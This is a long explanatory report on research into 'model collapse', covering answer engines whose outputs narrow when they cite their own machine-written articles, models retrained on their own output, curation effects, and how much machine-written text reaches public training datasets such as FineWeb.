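In one test, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 six web pages and asked it ten times, "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" (Twitch is a live-video site.) All ten answers mentioned Kai Cenat, five mentioned xQc and two mentioned Squeezie. The researchers then had the model expand one of its answers into an online article, replaced one of the six pages with it, and asked again. By the fifth round, all ten answers listed the same streamers. xQc now appeared every time, while Ninja, a frequent choice at the start, had disappeared.

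Druck and Smith ran 1,528 simulations of this kind, using 1,019 questions and the pages that ChatGPT or AI Overviews had cited for them. Most questions asked for a comparison of named things, such as restaurants or products. The rest, which they call editorial questions, asked for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. They tried three designs, with these results for the version of GPT-5.2 used in ChatGPT:

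| Design | What happens each round | Comparison questions collapsed at end | Editorial questions collapsed at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All (10 rounds) | The model's own articles replace every source | 88% | 91% |
| Replace One (20 rounds) | One of its articles replaces one original source | 88% | 95% |
| Search (30 rounds) | One of its articles joins a pool, and a search tool picks the ten best-matching passages | 77% | 75% |

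A comparison question counts as collapsed when all ten answers name the same things, and an editorial question when the answers in every pair checked paraphrase each other. Of all the simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. About 8% met the definition in the first round, before the model had read any of its own articles. In a control with no self-written articles, collapse didn't develop. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed in most of their Replace One runs. Gemini collapsed less often, on 80% of comparison questions and 69% of editorial ones.

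### Why one article can be enough

In the Replace One design, 23% of comparison questions had collapsed by the second round, when the model had read just one of its own articles among five to ten sources. The figure was 29% when the model had written all the sources.

Chance causes some narrowing. If none of the ten answers mentions a brand of descaler, articles based on those answers won't mention it either, and the brand may never return. But chance alone narrows the answers slowly. If half the sources mention a brand and each answer has an even chance of including it, the probability that all ten answers include it or all ten leave it out is only 0.2%, and a list usually has several such brands.

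The models sped this up by exaggerating what was common. Names generally appeared in more answers than sources, and a name in about five of ten sources came up roughly as often as one in all ten. The models also relied heavily on their own articles. In the second round, the citation rate was 39% for a model's own articles, 9% for other machine-written sources and 7% for human-written ones.

Druck and Smith tested whether the articles were cited more often because they were better. They had GPT-5.2 rate each source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, then compared only sources with top marks for relevance, organisation and answering the question directly. The citation rate was 38.2% for the 75 self-written articles and 13.3% for the 118 original sources. In a separate analysis that adjusted for all eight ratings, being self-written added 26 percentage points to the citation rate, while being machine-written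 added nothing.

This doesn't establish that models prefer their own prose. A self-written article restates an answer the model gave to the same question a round earlier, so it probably matches the next answer better than any original page could. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of matching content and familiar style. They haven't yet tested articles that a different model wrote from its own answer. Żatuchin found that models picked their own product descriptions hardly more often than expected, which is some reason to suspect that the matching content is responsible.

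The names that survive aren't necessarily the best or most popular. Each of nine runs of the Twitch question ended with a different pattern of surviving names. Even names that every initial answer mentioned dropped out about 7% to 10% of the time. Answers were somewhat less likely to collapse when the first ones were longer and named more things.

Graphite has a commercial interest in these results, because its marketing advice looks more valuable if a few early mentions can secure a lasting place in AI answers. But the researchers published their raw data and passed over several set-ups that collapsed faster, including ones with smaller models. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* reports the study and notes that it doesn't prove real AI search is already collapsing.

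### The machine-written share of ChatGPT's sources

These simulations would matter less if answer engines rarely used machine-written pages. Druck and Smith checked the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions with GPTZero, an AI-text detector. It classed 38.9% of them as "AI" or "Mixed" (partly written by people) in January 2026, and 42.7% in June.

A year earlier, Graphite had reported that AI-written text did badly in answer engines. In *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, only 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT were AI-written. In May 2026, Graphite still said that such articles "largely do not appear" in ChatGPT.

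The share of cited pages that were AI-written probably didn't double in a few months, because the two studies measured it differently. The 2025 study used another company's detector, included only articles and lists, and counted a page as AI-written only if more than half its text seemed machine-written. The questions also differed. In the newer study, 84% of the ChatGPT questions asked for comparisons, which marketers particularly target, and 41.1% of the pages cited for those were AI-written in January. For the editorial questions, which came from keywords Graphite had collected for its earlier work, the share was 20.6%, close to the old figure.

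The rise from January to June is better evidence of a real change, because the detector and the rule stayed the same. The share grew for both kinds of question, and for editorial questions it rose from 20.6% to 27.5%.

A high share of AI-written sources doesn't by itself make answers uniform. In the Replace One test, about 40% of the original sources for the comparison questions were AI-written, yet only about 3% of those questions got uniform answers at the start. The answers collapsed when the researchers added articles that repeated the model's own answer to the same question. Nobody knows how many of the pages ChatGPT cites repeat its own answers in this way.

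### Authors who copy the winners

Nobody in Druck and Smith's simulations writes a page in order to get cited. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues simulate authors who do. They began with 20 questions in each of six areas, including retail, news and debates, and between five and ten documents per question. Each round had four steps:

1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each question five times, in shuffled order, and the researchers averaged the results.
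2. A statistical model compared the top tenth with the rest on 25 measurable features, such as length, number of paragraphs and density of statistics. It picked the five features that best predicted success.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the losing documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average. The instructions told it to keep all factual claims and invent nothing.
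4. The researchers measured how the collection had changed. At every fifth round, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored each document's quality from 1 to 5.

If the ranking favored good work, documents closer to the winners' profile would tend to get higher quality scores. Gao and colleagues measured this with a correlation, where 1 means closeness and quality put the documents in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. Over 20 rounds, the average correlation fell from 0.12 to 0.05, with a drop in all six areas.

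The profile was therefore a poor guide to quality even before any rewriting. The decline was also uneven. In news, the correlation rose from 0.164 at the start to 0.191 at round 15, then ended at 0.060. In a control with randomly chosen rewriting targets, the correlation fell less in news and rose slightly in retail and debates. This supports the researchers' view that chasing the ranking caused the decline, but the debate control started at 0.009, so there was almost no agreement to lose.

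The documents hardly changed by these measures. Average quality fell from 2.82 to 2.79, with the largest drop, 0.18 points, in books and a small rise in retail. Average similarity of meaning rose from 0.521 to 0.526. One reason is that the rewriting instructions ruled out most changes of substance. An author in this simulation can add headings or shorten sentences, but can't switch from recommending vinegar to citric acid. Pages do become more alike in Dekel and colleagues' citation game, where publishers can change their advice. *CHASE* is reasonable evidence that copying the format of winning pages doesn't make pages uniform in content, but it doesn't test what happens when authors copy the advice.

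Even with these restrictions, an audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented claims in 3.4% of them. A document that never reaches the top tenth goes through about six rewrites in 20 rounds. If errors are independent and later rewrites don't remove them, about 18% of such documents would end up with at least one invented claim.

### New pages, new events and changing engines

None of these simulations includes people who keep publishing. In the Search design, a pool that starts with ten real sources is about three-quarters model-written after 30 rounds, because only the model adds to it. Druck and Smith left out new human pages to avoid guessing how many there would be, but the result probably depends on that number. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) includes continuing human contributions in a mathematical model. In its numerical experiments, a shared archive keeps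 growing in size and quality if machine output is moderate compared with human output and people still study for themselves. If machine text dominates and people rely too heavily on AI answers, human skill declines, then the archive, and eventually the models.

The simulations also include no outside events. The Twitch question is about the best streamers "currently", but no new star appears and nobody retires. Real events give people new things to write about and can lead search engines to favor recent pages, which could change an otherwise fixed list. Events matter less for a question like how to descale a kettle, where good advice may stay the same for decades.

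The simulated engines also follow fixed rules for all 30 rounds, while real engines change theirs, sometimes abruptly. Lawfare describes how ChatGPT largely stopped citing Reddit, possibly because of an obscure change by another company. In response to Graphite's study, OpenAI told Axios that it is "constantly refining" its search indexing, ranking and model behaviour. That is a fair objection to assuming fixed rules, but OpenAI didn't say whether any of its changes limit how often ChatGPT reads its own answers.

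Druck and Smith suggest that an engine could remove near-duplicates, filter out machine-written pages or encourage the model to give more varied answers, but they haven't tested these measures. Filtering out machine-written pages would have to be very accurate, because one missed article can be enough to start a collapse. It would also miss an article that a person wrote from a chatbot's list of recommendations.

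A page can affect an answer only if the engine retrieves it, and most of the simulations make this easier than it is in practice. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a live test in which four AI search tools cited a planted concept within a week, but most of the other planted topics did not appear. Many answers also involve no search. According to Graphite's *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking*, ChatGPT searched the web for 58% of comparison questions in August 2026. Druck and Smith, however, used only questions for which an engine had already retrieved sources.

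*LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether using several models protects variety on a shared web, since each might bring different habits. It used small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. The models started with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, split almost evenly between positive, neutral and negative. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the posts, wrote one-sentence answers about Bitcoin's prospects, and added one answer to the shared pool.

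The models became more alike instead. The distance between their average answers fell from about 20 to about 5, and each model's own answers became nearly identical to one another. This happened even though the researchers never removed the original posts and no ranker favoured machine text. But the number of posts each model read grew from 10 to about 100, which would by itself make their reading more similar. The experiment also covers only one question. A stronger test would use Druck and Smith's longer list of questions and have several current models publish to the same pool.

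## Retraining experiments: what happens when models learn from model output

In the retrieval simulations, only the pages changed, but in a retraining experiment the language models change too. Researchers train a model, have it produce new data, train another model on some mix of that output and the original data, and repeat. They call each round a generation.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

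The basic mechanism appears even without a language model. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 more from the new curve, and keep going. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, takes the sample's average as the centre and the average squared distance from it as the variance. The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the centre of the curve they came from, so the fitted variance is on average 1% too small. This shrinkage compounds, so after 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

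Most runs narrow further than that, because a few runs that stay wide pull up the average. The median after 100 generations is about 13%. Correcting the 1% bias doesn't stop the narrowing. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Random errors in the variance multiply from one generation to the next, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting variance.

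The same thing happens to advice. Suppose one kettle page in 100 recommends lemon juice, and each generation learns from 100 pages drawn at random from the previous generation's output. The first draw has a 37% chance of containing no lemon-juice page, in which case the advice can't come back. Eventually only one recommendation remains. Each recommendation's chance of being that one equals its original share of pages, so even if vinegar starts on 60% of pages, it has a 40% chance of disappearing.

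This kind of loss is very slow with large samples. Expected variance falls by one part in n each generation, where n is the sample size, so with a million samples the variance would take about 690,000 generations to halve. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, also note that variance usually takes too long to vanish for the loss to matter in practice.

Experiments that show damage within ten generations therefore probably involve other errors. Shumailov and colleagues name two that collecting more samples does not remove. The model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, or the training procedure may learn the data imperfectly.

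### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues, who coined the term "model collapse", tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then split the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and used the model to generate the 64 tokens that would follow each block. The generated text formed a dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation of the model.

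The researchers ran two versions of the experiment, five times each. In one, later generations of the model saw none of the original text. In the other, each generation also received a random 10% of it. Later generations predicted real Wikipedia text less well in both versions, but only slightly less well when they received some of the original text.

The published samples go up to generation 9. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, with some muddled dates. Generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations produced more of the kind of text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but they also accumulated new errors and produced some text that the first model never would have.

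Penalising repetition made the later models worse, so repeated phrases weren't the whole explanation. But the set-up favoured narrower wording from the start, because the models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Unusual wording therefore had little chance of reaching the next generation, even if the model had learned it perfectly.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

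In most early experiments, researchers replaced each generation's training data with the newest model's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the earlier data and adding the new output to it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Error on the original kind of story rose with every generation when the output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it.

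Accumulated datasets are also larger, which could have explained the result. To check, the researchers trained later generations on larger sets of purely synthetic (machine-made) stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so size alone didn't explain the benefit of keeping the old data. In a test with pictures of faces, however, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the model stopped producing details such as glasses.

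Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, which predicts a number by giving each of d inputs a weight. The first model learns from T real examples whose answers contain random noise of variance σ². Each later generation reuses the same inputs, with answers from the previous model plus fresh noise. The proof requires T to be at least d + 2, and inputs that are uncorrelated and vary equally. At generation n, the expected error is

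replacing: n · σ²d / (T − d − 1)

accumulating: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · σ²d / (T − d − 1)

The first expression, from earlier work by Dohmatob and co-authors, grows without limit. The sum in the second never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Generation n supplies only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the weights 1/n as much, and squaring that gives 1/n².

The table shows error as a multiple of the first model's. "Replace and grow" means discarding the old data but making each new synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. The last column assumes all the accumulated data is real and has many more examples than inputs.

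| Generation | Replace | Replace and grow | Accumulate | All real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | About 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | About 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | About 0.01 |

Accumulating data across generations keeps error from growing without limit, but later models never improve on the first, however much data they train on. By generation 10, the error is about 15 times that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

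### A floor under the error

Later in 2024, a conclusion appeared that sounds like the opposite. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that collapse persists in a mixed dataset unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing. They also use linear regression, but with a single round of training on N examples, of which a fraction p is synthetic. In the simplest case, with many more examples than inputs,

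error ≈ σ²d/N + p²c²

where c² is the average squared difference between the synthetic answers and the true ones. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so error levels off at p²c². Giving synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor but removes it only if the weight falls to zero.

According to the paper's abstract, training data that is as little as 1% synthetic can cause model collapse. This follows from the formula, but because p is squared, the floor is only 0.0001c² at p = 1%, compared with 0.25c² at p = 50%. If σ² and c² are both 1, the floor at 1% doesn't exceed the ordinary noise until there are 10,000 examples for every input. Bias from any source produces this floor, so human text with the same systematic error would have the same effect.

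Dohmatob and colleagues also tested language models, using GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, and another set of children's stories. As the share of imitation stories grew, the models gained less from additional data. The researchers expect the gains to stop eventually, but the experiment shows only a slowdown. Among models trained only on imitations, larger ones did better than smaller ones with less than about 10 billion tokens and worse with more than 30 billion.

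Language models had written the "real" stories in both this experiment and the one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. The results therefore show what happens when a model imitates any original dataset, but provide little evidence about qualities particular to human writing.

The two theories are compatible because they define collapse differently. Dohmatob and colleagues define it as the point where more data stops helping, which also happens with accumulation in the table. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for error that grows without limit. The floor also depends on synthetic data staying equally bad. If better models write better text, c² falls and so does the floor.

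### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions.

| Definition | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic error | Error on real data rises fast and severely |
| Any added error | Error is higher than with real data alone |
| Unbounded error | Error keeps growing without limit |
| Vanishing variance | Outputs approach a single result |
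| Changed scaling | Extra data no longer helps at the usual rate |
| Lost or merged modes | Distinct kinds of output disappear or blend |
| Lost tails | Rare cases disappear |
| Hallucinated data | The model produces things the real data would never contain |

Researchers have disagreed about what the same result shows. In a 2023 experiment by Alemohammad and co-authors, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the levelling off as evidence that models avoid collapse when their output is added to the original training data instead of replacing it.

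The bell curve example shows how easily a single paper can blur definitions. Shumailov and colleagues also proved that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance grows because the curve's centre wanders, not because its tails vanish. In a typical run, the centre soon stops moving because the curve has become very narrow, but the average distance keeps growing because of rare runs in which the curve stays wide.

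Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid the most dramatic scenarios, many of which assume that all earlier data disappears, but that losing rare data is a real threat. Two of the four authors, Schaeffer and Koyejo, have a stake in the argument because they also worked on the accumulation paper. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still describe collapse as generally irreversible. That fairly describes a closed loop with no original data left, but a developer who kept the old data can retrain on it.

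Some damage fits none of the eight definitions neatly. Shi, Wu and colleagues retrained an image generator on its own pictures and found that it went from generating new images to copying its training set. This shift came later if the first model was trained on more images. The shift also occurred when the researchers kept all earlier images but trained each generation on a fixed-size sample of them to save computing time. Choosing a more varied sample slowed it.

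### When people choose what to keep

In the experiments so far, researchers train a new model on its predecessor's output without first selecting the best of it. On the web, people publish the answers they like and share some pages more than others. Researchers call this "curation", and it can narrow a model's output far faster than random sampling does.

Ferbach and co-authors modelled curation by a single fixed preference in 2024. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) set out that model in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* before extending it. Each round, the current model produces several candidates, and a curator picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is a score for how much the curator likes it. The next model learns from the picks. With many candidates and perfect learning, each output's share changes by the rule

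new share = old share × e^r / (average of e^r over all outputs)

Outputs that score above average gain share every round, and the gains compound. Suppose a model recommends vinegar half the time and citric acid half the time, and curators shown one of each pick vinegar 60% of the time. Each round multiplies the odds of vinegar by 1.5. After five rounds, vinegar's share is 88%, and after ten it is 98%. A larger dataset slows the random loss of lemon juice but not this shift toward vinegar.

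The narrowing is also an improvement by the curators' own standard, because the average score rises each round. This helps readers if the curators prefer vinegar because it works better. But citric acid would disappear in the same way if they preferred vinegar pages merely for being more cheerful.

New human data prevents complete collapse. If half of each round's training text comes from people who remain evenly divided, vinegar settles at 59%. With only a tenth from such people, it settles at 87%. Both figures assume that people stay evenly divided, which is doubtful if they ask the model before they write.

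### More than one preference

Falahati and colleagues study curators who disagree. Each selection follows one preference with probability q and a second with probability 1 − q. Under certain conditions, each preference's favoured outputs persist indefinitely.

The curators who share a preference make a fixed share of the picks. If citric-acid answers become rare, the curators who prefer them still give most of their picks to the few available, so each such answer gets many more picks than it would if citric-acid answers were common.

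The proof assumes that the two sets of favourites don't overlap, that the first model already produces some of each, and that everything else loses share under the combined rule. The preferences also have to differ enough. Falahati and colleagues use a leakage factor to measure how much each preference rewards the other's favourites, and it is close to 0 when the preferences are very different. If both preferences have equal influence and a leakage of 0.1, each set of favourites has a long-run share between 44% and 56%. With leakage of 0.4, the guaranteed range widens to between 17% and 83%. A preference that curators apply 10% of the time has no guaranteed minimum share if its leakage is 0.1.

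Only the favourite answers survive. If lemon juice is nobody's favourite, it disappears, just as it would with a single preference. A page that fairly compares vinegar and citric acid could disappear in the same way.

In an experiment with small photographs in ten classes, each preference favoured one class, such as airplanes. The researchers generated 50,000 images in each round and kept 2,500 of them. They measured variety using entropy, which is 0 if all images belong to one class and 2.3 if the ten classes are equally common.

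| Preferences applied | Variety at the end |
|---|---|
| One | 0.03 |
| Two, split 30/70 | 0.04 |
| Two, split 40/60 | 0.79 |
| Two, split 50/50 | 1.10 |
| Five, equally | 1.69 |

Five preferences with equal influence preserved about as much variety as five equally common classes would have. But a preference with 30% of the influence did almost nothing to preserve variety. The theory allows this when leakage is high, though imperfect training could also explain it. A sizeable minority of curators may therefore not be enough to maintain variety. The text experiment is less informative about the web because its two preferences concerned only the length of GPT-2's output.

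### Curation that backfires

According to Ferbach and co-authors, more curation always brings a model closer to what its users want if the model learns only from its own output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that more curation can fail to do this when two models also learn from each other.

The researchers trained two image models on equal parts real images and synthetic ones that a scoring rule had selected. The "warm" model's simulated users liked warm colours, and the "cool" model's liked cool ones. The researchers then gave the warm model 2,000 extra selected images each round, which raised the selected share of its data from 50% to 60%. When 30% or less of its synthetic data came from the cool model, the extra images moved the warm model closer to its users' taste. In one setting where the cool model supplied a larger share, the extra images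 moved the warm model further from that taste, because many of them pulled it towards cool colours.

Curating a model's training data for some quality can reduce that quality in the model, even when the curated data has more of it. Suppose models A and B learn from each other's output, and curation makes A's kettle guides one unit clearer but one unit less detailed. Both changes pass to B and return to A in altered form. If the extra clarity eventually raises A's clarity by 2 units but the lost detail lowers it by 2.5, A ends up half a unit less clear. The paper's own worked example also ends with a loss of half a unit. With its published numbers, repeated retraining would move the models away from that outcome, but other numbers produce the same reversal in a pair of models that does stabilize.

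The evidence of harm is weaker for text. Zhang, Wei and Zhang trained one small language model to summarise long articles and another to paraphrase short passages, using only each other's data. Neither model's score on its own task changed much, which suggests that learning from another model may have little effect when the two do different jobs.

### Networks of models

With more than two models, it matters which ones learn from which. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent each model as a point and draw an arrow from it to every model that learns from its output. Human text is also a point, but no arrows lead to it. They assume that all the models are trained to learn the same thing.

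A model can stay accurate without training directly on human text if information from a stable source reaches it through other models. Direct training on human text does not always prevent collapse, which here means having much more error than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. Suppose model A is trained only on its own output, and model B is trained on both A's output and human text. A's errors grow each generation, and B keeps picking them up. Training A on B's output as well would fix this, because information from human text would then reach A through B.

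Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, let the models start from different real data. They first ask whether the network settles after a small disturbance. Each model amplifies or dampens the errors it receives from others. The proof guarantees stability only if errors shrink each time they go around any loop in the network, so a single loop that amplifies them voids the guarantee. A longer loop isn't safer if every step amplifies errors equally.

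The second question is whether the models stay different from one another. Wei and colleagues represent each model by the average features of its output, and measure diversity as the variance of those averages. If links run equally in both directions, every model uses λ parts of synthetic data to one part real, and each model reproduces its training mix exactly, then

diversity between models ≤ diversity between their real datasets / (1 + λμ)²

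where μ measures how well connected the network is. If every model learns equally from all the models, including itself, μ is 1. With 20% synthetic data, λ is 0.25, and the models keep at most 64% of the original diversity. With 50%, they keep at most 25%. If two groups of models have only weak links between them, μ is close to 0 and the differences can last much longer.

This measure doesn't cover variety within one model's output. In the experiments, one image model started with real photographs of only cats and deer, while another started with horses, ships and trucks. Training on each other's images could widen the range of both models while making them more alike. The four models generally became more alike faster with more synthetic data and more links between them. Image quality also fell as the synthetic share rose, and a failing model can look "diverse" only because its errors differ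 from the other models' output.

### Which assumptions resemble the web

The web is closer to accumulation than to replacement because old pages persist. Common Crawl keeps earlier copies, and developers can keep their own. The established sites whose newer pages read more like machine text are also adding to the web. But some replacement still happens, as when an owner has AI rewrite an old guide and so removes the original from future crawls. A developer who trains mainly on recent pages also moves closer to replacement.

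People continue to publish new text, which makes the web more favourable than Gerstgrasser and colleagues' set-up, where all new data is synthetic. If half of each generation's new examples were real, roughly the split that Graphite reports for new English articles, the same regression equations give an error at generation 10 of about 0.33 times the first model's, compared with 1.55 times with no new real data, and the error would keep falling towards zero. But the equations treat models' errors as random noise that averages out, and a bias shared by every model would not average out. The human share also varies by subject. It could be far below half for programming questions that people now take to a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow.

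Many models contribute to the web, and most of them probably learn from overlapping collections of pages. They are more like a densely connected network than a set of isolated models, so Wei and colleagues' formula suggests that differences between them will shrink even if no model breaks down. Wu and colleagues note that language, region and licensing limit what some developers can use. These limits could preserve differences between groups of models.

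Selection on the web is also non-random, because people choose which answers to publish, ranking systems determine which pages others see, and developers filter what they collect. Readers' tastes vary, which is a reason to use Falahati and colleagues' version with several preferences. But if most pages reach readers through a few engines that reward similar features, selection may work more like a single preference with very large influence. Curation experiments have used class labels, colours and text length as stand-ins for preference. None has used a search engine's ranking to choose which human-written and machine-written pages the next model learns from.

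## Evidence from real training data and from pages planted for models

Machine-written pages get into the public datasets that developers use to train language models. Their effect on models is much harder to determine, because the large pretraining studies haven't compared models trained on the same crawl with and without those pages.

### From a crawl to a training set

FineWeb is a public dataset of about 15 trillion tokens that the AI company Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A program extracted the main text from each page's code, leaving out menus and other boilerplate. Simple filters removed adult sites, pages that weren't in English and repetitive text. The researchers then removed near-copies and used rules to filter out badly formatted pages, such as ones where few lines end in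 punctuation.

For a smaller dataset called FineWeb-Edu, the researchers also had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They then trained a small classifier to imitate these ratings and kept only the pages it scored 3 or higher.

| After this step | Trillions of tokens left |
|---|---|
| Extraction and simple filters | 36 |
| Removal of near-copies | 20 |
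| Formatting rules (FineWeb) | 15 |
| Educational score (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 |

Developers can then mix this web text with books, code and other sources, and may save the most polished text for the last stage of training.

No step in this process checks whether a person wrote the page, but several affect how much machine text survives. The program that removes near-copies compares five-word sequences. If two pages share 80% of their sequences, the program has a 92% chance of matching them. If someone copies a kettle guide and replaces one word in ten at random, the two versions share only about 42% of their sequences, and the chance of a match falls to about 1%. A chatbot's paraphrase usually changes far more words than that, so this step removes copied pages but hardly any reworded ones.

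The amount of machine text in a dataset also depends on the age of its pages, so two developers who start from the same web can end up with quite different amounts. Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies only within each snapshot, because removing them across snapshots as well hardly improved their models. A page that stays online for years can therefore appear in FineWeb many times, which favours older, human-written text. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a public dataset that favours newer text instead. The newer Common Crawl snapshots made up 14% of its raw crawls by size but supplied 58% of its cleaned text.

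### Why machine text passes quality filters

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and keep the information the same. They scored both versions with three quality classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's, and all three gave the rewrites higher average scores. At the usual cutoff of 3, between 5% and 7% of the rewrites passed although their originals had scored 2 or lower. That is a large effect, since the FineWeb-Edu filter normally keeps only about 8% of FineWeb's text.

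When people rated 100 of the documents on the same scale, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's, the kind of rater that FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained to imitate. The gap may be smaller for ordinary pages, because the researchers picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting. A clearer page may also deserve a higher score for teaching.

Some filters are trained to recognize good text using examples that language models wrote. A developer can train a classifier to tell a trusted collection from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that most resemble it, according to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025). For DCLM, another widely used public dataset, the trusted collection included instructions and answers generated by a language model, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025). *GneissWeb* (2025)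 combined two classifiers, one trained on this kind of collection and on popular Reddit explanations, and the other trained partly on synthetic text.

A web page that sounds like a chatbot's answer should do well under such filters, though the size of its advantage is uncertain. *Gaperon* (2025) found that some quality filters favoured another kind of unwanted text, raising the proportion of leaked test questions in the training data.

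Short, informal AI-generated text may also get through filtering. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated YouTube comments with models from nine providers. They report that the comments remained usable after the kind of filtering developers apply to training data. Combining models brought the variety of the comments closer to that of human comments, but a gap remained.

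The most direct evidence that unlabelled machine text reaches training sets comes from the datasets themselves. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran an AI-text detector on FineWeb-Edu and on the part of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC that contains no deliberately synthetic text. In both, the estimated probability of AI text was flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply, as did the frequency of "delve", "rich tapestry" and two other telltale phrases. These trends don't show whether filtering raised or lowered the machine-written share, which Visokay and colleagues estimate at about 24% of sufficiently long pages in the August 2026 crawl.

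### Models trained on crawls from different years

Hugging Face looked for damage from this text in 2024. For the *FineWeb* blog post, its researchers trained two models on each of the 96 snapshots. Each of the 192 models had 1.8 billion parameters and learned from 27 billion tokens. Some snapshots produced much better models than others, and the last few did well. The researchers also counted seven phrases that ChatGPT overuses and found that they rose steeply in the recent snapshots.

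The researchers concluded that synthetic text at least didn't seem to "drastically harm" the data. That conclusion is reasonable for the web of early 2024 and for models of that size. But the snapshots differed in which sites they covered, and the researchers couldn't explain why some older ones did so badly. Those differences could easily hide a small benefit or harm from AI text. The scores also came from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and a model can keep scoring well on these while its range of phrasing or advice narrows.

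Thomas and colleagues trained separate models, each with 411 million parameters, on text from single years. The models predicted text from nearby years best, and predicted earlier text better than later text. A model trained on the web of 2016 is therefore at a disadvantage on web text from 2024, whether people or AI wrote it. The length, topics and grammar of web text were already changing long before 2022, and Common Crawl changed which sites it visited. AI text may have sped up the recent changes, but these comparisons can't isolate its effect.

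### Synthetic text that developers make

Developers also add machine-written text to training data on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's researchers rephrased two trillion tokens for Nemotron-CC. Researchers can run controlled experiments with this kind of text because the developer knows the source page, writes the rephrasing instructions and sets the share of machine text in the training data.

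For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), one of the largest such studies, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text: rephrased web pages, and "textbooks" that a model wrote from scratch around keywords or outlines drawn from the web. They measured how well each model predicted text from varied sources, including Wikipedia.

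With a large training budget, models trained on one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone gave notably worse results. A model trained on one-third textbooks overtook one trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a model trained on two-thirds textbooks stayed behind.

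Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text, so rephrasing may have helped partly by cleaning up bad pages, and might help less for a developer who already filters heavily. Kang and colleagues also ran only one round of training on synthetic text, and they describe their results as mixed evidence on model collapse.

Niklaus and colleagues, most of whom work at Hugging Face, tested more formats. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on the best existing web dataset they tested gave an average of 13.77.

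| Web pages rewritten as | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
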